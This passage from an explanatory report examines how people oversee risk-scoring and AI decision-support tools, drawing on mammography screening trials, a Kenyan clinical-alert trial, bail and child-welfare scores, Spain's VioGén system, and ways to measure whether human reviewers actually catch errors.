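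An optimistic reading is that these experiments mostly test a badly designed job, in which the software gives a complete answer and a person approves it. Results improve when the person can contribute something of their own. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that the journal *Radiology* published the eye-tracking study and, a week later, another study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

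The evidence for the pessimistic view of human review is stronger, because several experiments altered the advice and directly observed the harm. The case for better design relies more on comparing experiments that differed in many ways, although the traffic-light trial was randomised. But the pessimistic results do not show that removing the reviewer would be safer. Even the inexperienced mammogram readers corrected a fifth of the wrong suggestions, and whether that outweighed their wrong overrides depends on how serious each kind of error is. An organisation should therefore assume that a plain approval step catches few errors until a test of its own staff shows otherwise.

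### What short tasks leave out

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Sessions this short cannot show how trust, boredom or skill develop over months of using a particular system. Spatola reports from his own research that software giving direct answers led people to rely on it more over time, and that they then became less able to detect even obvious errors.

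People may also lose the skill they need to check the AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

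Long experience could also make people better at intervening. A nurse who has used the same warning score for a year may know that it rises too much when one sensor is faulty, and she can ask a colleague about a doubtful alert. She is also responsible for a real patient, unlike a volunteer looking at tissue images. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well she intervenes. Repeating a planted-error test on the same staff after three, six and twelve months would show which, provided the errors remained about as rare as those in their ordinary work.

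## Trials of workflows routed by a risk score

A randomised trial can show whether a threshold helps anyone once staff rely on it in routine work. Researchers randomly choose which staff see the score, or which patients it is shown for, and compare results with and without it. The trial tests the software, the cut-off and the human response together, because all three have to work before anyone benefits.

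Suppose a hospital's warning score flags 80 of 100 deteriorating patients, nurses act on half of the alerts, and a quarter of the patients they act on are saved as a result. The hospital saves 10 patients. Another hospital's score flags only 40 of 100, but its nurses act on every alert, so it also saves 10. A trial would give the same result at both hospitals, although the first needs its nurses to act on more alerts and the second needs a lower cut-off.

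### Sweden: one radiologist or two

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one alone misses more cancers. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden used software to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

The software, a commercial product called Transpara, gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2% of scans in the trial scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that in earlier studies of past scans, the same software version had given a 10 to 87% to 90% of the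 cancers found at screening. The cut-off was therefore based on how cancers were distributed across the scores, not on a stated value for a missed cancer or an hour of reading.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists turned these marks on after first looking at the scan themselves. They had instructions to recall women with a score above 9.8, about 1% of the total, for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

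The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
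| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Before the trial, the researchers set a risk tolerance by deciding to accept a rise of up to 20% in exchange for the saved work. At the control group's rate, that would be about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI workflow therefore met the limit, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

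Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer cancers appearing afterwards (interval cancers). Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, but if the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would probably have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat, but others might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, so they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

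The trial also had a monitoring limit that allowed the researchers to stop it if, after 80,000 women, the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000, compared with the usual 5. The actual rate was 6.1. The limit was rather loose, because a drop from 5 to 3 per 1,000 in a group of 40,000 women would mean 80 fewer cancers detected. Routine monitoring of recall rates might have revealed such a drop earlier.

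### What the Swedish cut-off contributed

Lång and colleagues break down the cancers found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group by risk score.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist spends about 100 hours reading low-scoring scans for each cancer found among them. A programme could save most of its remaining reading time by leaving those scans unread, but it would miss 6 of the 244 cancers. MASAI did not test this approach, and a health authority would first have to decide whether finding one cancer is worth 100 hours of a radiologist's time.

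The table does not show why radiologists in the AI group found more cancers. Extra reading does not explain it, because they did fewer readings. The marks may have drawn their attention to small tumours. The visible scores may also have changed how readily they flagged a scan. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. No group in the trial had only the marks or only the routing, so nobody can separate these effects.

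Human judgement also mattered. Among the first 490 women with a score above 9.8, radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls to the group's 861, an increase of 35%. In laboratory experiments, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, but in this trial they rejected most of the software's strongest warnings, and the false-alarm rate barely changed. Most of these radiologists had more than five years of experience, and less experienced readers might have rejected fewer warnings.

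### Germany: a "normal" label and a late warning

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), used two cut-offs, each applied to the score from a separate AI model. Software from the company Vara labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it gave a warning only after a radiologist had judged the scan harmless, showing the suspicious area and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. The developers had used past German scans to set the cut-offs so that about 60% of scans would be labelled "normal" and 1.5% would qualify for a warning. Like the alarm count used to choose the cut-off at the Korean hospital, these targets measure workload and not harm.

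Two radiologists still read every scan, unlike in MASAI. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans qualified for a warning, but in many cases the radiologist had already flagged the scan, so the software displayed only 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of these warnings (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 warnings shown. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have found some of them. The researchers do not know how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

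The "normal" label was also sometimes wrong. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite the label, and 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read the scans labelled "normal", the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. This calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

The researchers estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the scans it had labelled normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the old viewer could enlarge all four pictures at once. As a result, the AI group contained too many healthy women, and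 the researchers had to replace their original analysis plan.

The new method adjusted for the AI label and for which radiologists had read the scan. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment more than doubled this gap without changing its direction, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. In situ cancers accounted for more than half of the estimated increase, a larger share than in Sweden.

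Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gave the software a larger role. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any scan the software scored above a preset threshold went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had judged it normal. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

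### Kenya: when a clinician has to stop and look

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the entries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow comes with a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

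The routing threshold at Penda's clinics is a set of written instructions and examples, not a number. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red warning. In early tests, the tool also gave red warnings for many gaps in patients' histories. These warnings were not unreasonable, but acting on them all would have changed the clinics' habits too much, so Penda loosened the rule.

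In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had it rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters judged written records, so the tool might have improved the notes more than the care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

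The study could measure how clinicians responded to warnings because the software also ran in the background for those without the tool and logged the warnings it would have given. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so seeing the warnings made little difference. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each one how their share compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% less common with the tool in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% less common afterwards. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during that first month, so coaching was not the only change.

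The colours did correspond to quality. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Because about a third of green visits still had errors, an officer should not take green to mean that the treatment is correct.

In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a later trial with patient outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment counted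 as a failure if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Independent doctors judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better with the tool.

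The same doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officers' choice justified in 28% of cases. This suggests that the warnings were better than the officers' responses to them. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda's earlier roll-out had included coaching and comparisons with colleagues.

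The control group may also have performed unusually well. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and Penda had introduced a simpler version of the tool in 2024, so many officers in the control group had probably used it before. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering red warnings, which appeared at some point in 45% of their visits at the start and 35% at the end. If officers kept such habits after losing access, the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

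An average can hide a large benefit to a few patients. Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026). One such child among 4,700 patients would barely change the failure rate, and a single case cannot show how often this happens.

### Hospital alerts

Two large randomised trials of hospital alerts have reported fewer deaths. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested CONCERN, which estimates risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue usual care. Across about 61,000 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in units that used the system. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely,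 and the system may have helped partly because staff moved patients in time. A benefit this large from a warning is surprising, so a repeat trial would be useful.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) tested a much simpler alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alert used no machine learning. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Forty-five wards in Saudi Arabia switched it on in random order. After adjustment, patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. If a rule this simple can help, much of an alert's benefit may come from bringing staff to the bedside rather than from estimating risk precisely.

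### Wisconsin: a score that changed little

At a first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a simple weighting of criminal history and age to give the judge scores for the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, including how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, and recommends cash bail or release on a signature.

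Researchers provided the assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not see or manipulate the numbers, so the assignment was essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

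| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Giving the judge the recommendation increased agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

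Judging whether the decisions got better is harder, because nobody can observe what a person would have done under a decision that the judge did not make. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved if released. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would offend if released. It follows that

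change in error rate = change in share given cash bail + 2 × change in share released who then offend.

Suppose the score raises the share of defendants given cash bail from 25% to 27% and lowers the share who are released and then offend from 10% to 9%. For every hundred defendants, two more are given cash bail, one of whom would have offended if released. The judge avoids one error but makes another by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended, so the error rate stays the same.

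In the real data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate. Always following the formula would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would have behaved. The judge's frequent overrides were therefore probably not a failure of the system, and the rate at which judges followed the score would have been a misleading measure of success.

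The trial covered a single judge, so it provides little evidence of how others would respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same data to simulate additional judges and examine how an experiment's design affects the measured result. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the data to look for better scoring rules, but such a rule would need a new trial because judges might respond to it differently.

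### Where the threshold made a difference

| Study | What the threshold triggers | Change in what people did | Change in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A second radiologist | 44% fewer readings, more cancers found | Interval cancers within the agreed limit, no proven fall |
| PRAIM | A "normal" label or a late warning | Radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of warnings | More cancers found, interval cancers left to later follow-up |
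| AI Consult | A warning the officer must acknowledge | Better notes and plans, 20% of red warnings followed fully | No clear change in treatment failure |
| CONCERN | A warning to the care team | More transfers to intensive care | Fewer deaths |
| Dane County | A recommendation to the judge | Agreement up by 5.6 points | Accuracy of decisions unchanged |

In MASAI, the software used the threshold to assign each scan to one or two radiologists, and nobody had to agree with the score first. In Kenya and Wisconsin, a person had to be persuaded before the score changed what was done, and often that person was not persuaded. This might be one reason the effects differ, though the studies also differ in almost every other way.

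None of these trials randomly compared two thresholds for the same software. They can show that a workflow with a particular cut-off did better or worse than no software, but not that another cut-off would have done worse. One obstacle to comparing thresholds is the number of women a trial would need. A trial of whether Swedish scans that score 8 or 9 should also have a second reader would need about 350,000 women with those scores in each group. This assumes that the second reader would raise detection by a tenth from 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since only 16% of women had those scores, the programme would have to screen more than 4 million.

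Some ways of studying a cut-off take fewer resources than a trial. A programme could give every scan that scores 8 or 9 a second reading for a year and count the cancers that only the second radiologist found. A hospital can log the alerts that a lower cut-off would have produced, as Penda did with its hidden warnings, although that does not show how staff would have responded. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention studies that compare people just above and just below a cut-off. These people are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to what the threshold triggered. The comparison covers only cases near the existing cut-off, so it cannot show what would happen at a distant one.

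### How far the results carry over

MASAI used one software version, one make of scanner and one reading centre. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on past scans. Of the cancers found at screening, 93.5% received a score of 10 from the newer version, up from 87.1% with the older one. Both versions gave that score to roughly 45% of interval cancers. A programme that kept the cut-off at 10 after the update would therefore, in effect, be using a different threshold. PRAIM's software went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the underlying models, so its result is an average over several versions.

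A new site can have the same effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 British sites, where it had no influence on care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed to be recalibrated. In Kenya, Penda's clinics already had audits and feedback, so they may have had less room for improvement than other clinics. The University of Birmingham, one of the trial's institutions, also cautions in its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

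Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to join MASAI, so its results probably apply to the whole local programme. In PRAIM, the radiologists chose when to use the software, and those who liked it contributed more cases, so a hospital that makes the software compulsory may have less enthusiastic users.

The trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in its group, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Penda handles around 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate the tool could cause about 250 serious harms a year if every clinician used it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting even a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

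## Records of how people override deployed systems

Most decision support never goes through a randomised trial, but nearly all of it produces a log, which can include each score, the software's recommendation and the person's decision. From these records, an organisation can calculate its override rate, the share of outputs that people depart from. It can also see which cases people overrode and what happened in those cases later.

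An override log does not show what would have happened after the opposite decision. Suppose software recommends that a child welfare office investigate 100 families, and supervisors close 30 of the cases without a visit. If children from two of those 30 families later enter foster care, the records do not show whether a visit would have prevented it. If the office visits the other 70 families and no child comes to harm, the records do not show whether the visits helped or the children were never in danger.

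Frequent agreement does not prove that the software influenced people's decisions, because they might have made the same ones without it. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the formula in 70% of cases where the judge never saw it.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a risk score for child welfare reports in August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. The county decides whether to investigate the other reports, about four-fifths of the total, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), before staff had the tool, they investigated almost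 half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

The tool uses county records, such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail, to estimate how likely a court is to remove a child from home within two years. It converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score of any child in the household. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, investigation became the default. The county called this a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still close the case.

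The county now calls this default the high-risk protocol and applies it to scores of 18 to 20 if a child under 16 lives in the home. It has added a low-risk protocol, which sets the default to no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. In both cases, staff see the name of the protocol instead of the score, and supervisors may override the default. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

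*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Among reports that qualified for the default, staff investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it. Most of the agreement therefore predates the tool, and the tool's own effect was probably closer to 13 percentage points.

Supervisors overrode the default about a quarter of the time in an early study and 34% of the time in De-Arteaga and colleagues' data. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of the default recommendations between December 2016 and November 2018, which implies an override rate of 39%. These figures cover different periods and may leave out different reports, so they do not establish a trend.

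### When the tool displayed wrong scores

After the launch, the county found that a technical fault had caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, mainly by reading zeros where the records contained other values. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores so they could compare how staff responded to right and wrong ones on real cases, a comparison that would be unethical to set up as an experiment.

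| What the screener saw | What the correct score was | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation as the default | All such reports | 66% |
| Investigation as the default | Too low for the default | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | about 30% |

Staff were much better at noticing danger that the score had understated than at dismissing false warnings. Their d′, the measure used in the laboratory experiments, was about 0.8 for telling understated scores from the others in the 11-to-15 range, but only a little over 0.2 for identifying wrong defaults. They overrode 43% of the wrong defaults, so more than half of those families still got an investigation that the tool should not have recommended. Having to get the supervisor's approval may have discouraged some overrides.

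Later findings suggest that staff picked the right cases. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been understated, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Screeners may have produced this pattern without recognising any errors. They could listen to the caller and read the family's records, which still contained the correct information, and relying on these while largely ignoring the score would have produced much the same results. Some recalculated scores also differed because records had changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different suspect, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these changes to matter less.

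The staff had learned to do the job without a score, and newer colleagues might rely on it more. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had shown the information behind each score. An analyst might also have found it by noticing that screeners kept investigating families with very low scores. Override records can therefore help an organisation monitor its software as well as its staff.

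### Racial gaps with and without the staff

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the county's decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The last row of the table uses the paper's data with a stricter cut-off.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
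|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, every child it rates high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced a disparity that the tool alone would have created. The size of that reduction depends on the cut-off. In their main comparison, 58% of children would have been investigated under the tool alone, well above the share that staff investigated. With a stricter cut-off, the tool's disparity is smaller but still larger than the staff's.

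Their accuracy comparison was less stable. They first found the tool 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff, but 2 points less accurate after the county supplied a corrected dataset. They no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is especially hard to measure here because the tool predicts removal from home, and the decision to investigate makes removal more likely.

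Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They compare its actual use with earlier practice and estimate that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 19% overall and by 46% among children with the same score. The change was largest at the highest scores, where investigation was usually the default, and it came partly from investigating more white families. The researchers do not settle whether this benefited the families. Two of the three helped build the tool under contract to the county.

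In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, which covers a later version, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) also found that racial differences generally narrowed, but they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic. Stronger evidence comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where researchers randomly varied whether staff could see a similar score. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-scoring children.

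Allegheny County still uses its Family Screening Tool. The county's official web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. That differs from the likelihood of removal, because a court can remove a child who would have been safe, and harm can go unnoticed. Families cannot find out their scores, according to Associated Press reporting published by the Pulitzer Center. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

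### Judges in Kentucky

Overrides can also widen racial gaps. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the ratings more closely. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the racial gap in release without a cash bond grew as a result.

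A statewide override rate would have hidden both patterns. The records cannot show what each judge knew about each defendant, so some of the overrides may have been justified. But if people with the same rating are treated differently by race, a court should be able to explain why, and it can only find such differences by breaking down its overrides by group.

### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. It operates throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software adds up the answers using preset weights, a method from classical statistics rather than modern machine learning.

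The resulting level largely determines the woman's protection. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains that at the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her home. Officers may override the level only to raise it, so they cannot correct an overstated risk.

Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* reports that officers, who could override the software's risk level, kept it in 95% of cases, and argues that the system was therefore making the decision. The audit also reports that 45% of women received the lowest rating, meaning the software found no appreciable risk.

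About 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported further harm, according to Interior Ministry figures published by *The New York Times* and quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). If 450 of every 1,000 women receive the lowest rating, about 36 of them would report further harm. The same article reports that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after the police accepted a "low risk" score (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024).

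These deaths do not show how many women the system saved, and The Star reports that it has reduced repeat attacks overall. Police records also cannot show how accurate the high ratings are, because if officers guard a woman's home and her former husband stays away, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have deterred him.

Spain revised the system in January 2025, after officials faced questions about its effectiveness. The new version no longer tells officers that a woman is at "no risk" and requires more detailed information from them, according to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025). Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) says the new version also has new risk indicators and better-calibrated algorithms. Removing a falsely reassuring label is sensible, but the benefit will depend on what the police do for women at the new lowest level.

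### Clinical alerts

Doctors override prescription warnings far more often than Spanish officers override VioGén. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found override rates between 49% and 96%. Most of these alerts use simple rules rather than AI, but someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

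A 90% override rate suggests that the threshold is too low, but does not prove it. If every override is correct, doctors get nine needless alerts for each one they act on. By the cost formula, the alerts are still worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than nine times as bad as a needless interruption. That could easily be true of a fatal drug interaction, but probably not of a duplicate prescription for a mild painkiller.

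*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) shows why an organisation should also check whether overrides were right. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A stricter threshold would suit the allergy alerts, but it would hide good advice about kidney function, so the hospital should instead find out why doctors were ignoring those alerts.

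### What a low override rate means

A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that people have stopped checking it. For example, two hypothetical offices could both have an override rate of 5% for these different reasons.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 34 | 10 |
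| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 | 190 |

An ordinary log contains only the number of outputs and overrides, so it does not show how well staff detect errors. Offices A and B have identical counts, but Office A's staff catch 85% of the errors. Office B's staff override 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

Planting errors would quickly distinguish the two offices. If a tester added 50 wrong outputs, Office A should catch about 42 and Office B two or three. Planting wrong outputs is harder when software predicts the future, because nobody yet knows the right answer. A tester can instead corrupt an input, for example by deleting an earlier assault from the data behind a score, and see whether the officer notices. The Allegheny fault was an accidental test of this kind. A deliberate test should use closed cases, or let a supervisor correct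 the score before anyone acts on it.

Another method is a blind second review, in which a qualified colleague decides a sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first decision. Among 100 accepted outputs, the colleague should find about 20 errors at Office B and fewer than one at Office A. Because competent people disagree about hard cases, the office should first measure how often two unaided reviewers differ. In Allegheny, investigators never see the score, so they provide a partial check, but only on families the screeners chose to investigate. To find cases the screeners wrongly dismissed, someone would have to review a sample of the dismissed reports.

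Time records can expose the most cursory reviews. If reading a file takes four minutes and the typical approval takes ten seconds, people are usually approving files without reading them in full. Longer times are less informative because a person may have left the file open while doing something else, which a required minimum time would encourage.

### How staff move a threshold without changing it

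Staff can change the threshold they apply without anyone changing the written one. In the opening hospital example, if nurses learn to open only the alerts that would also pass the higher cut-off B, the hospital is in practice using B, even though its documents still list the 80% sensitivity of cut-off A.

People can also disregard scores that have no alert attached. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. They did not oppose such tools on principle. A change from 9 to 11 would probably have made no difference to them.

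Limited staff can also shift a threshold. Allegheny's overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it can. Suppose a quarter of reports qualify for the default, and staff go from investigating 58% of these to 71%. To keep the total at 45%, the rate for all other reports must fall from about 41% to 36%. The threshold of 18 therefore affects families far below it, although no rule applies it to them. A quota can have the opposite effect, because staff may have to investigate weaker cases at the end of a quiet month to meet it.

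The effort of overriding a score can also affect whether people do it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it. Such a screener might dismiss a doubtful report scored 17 but let the same report go to investigation if it scored 18.

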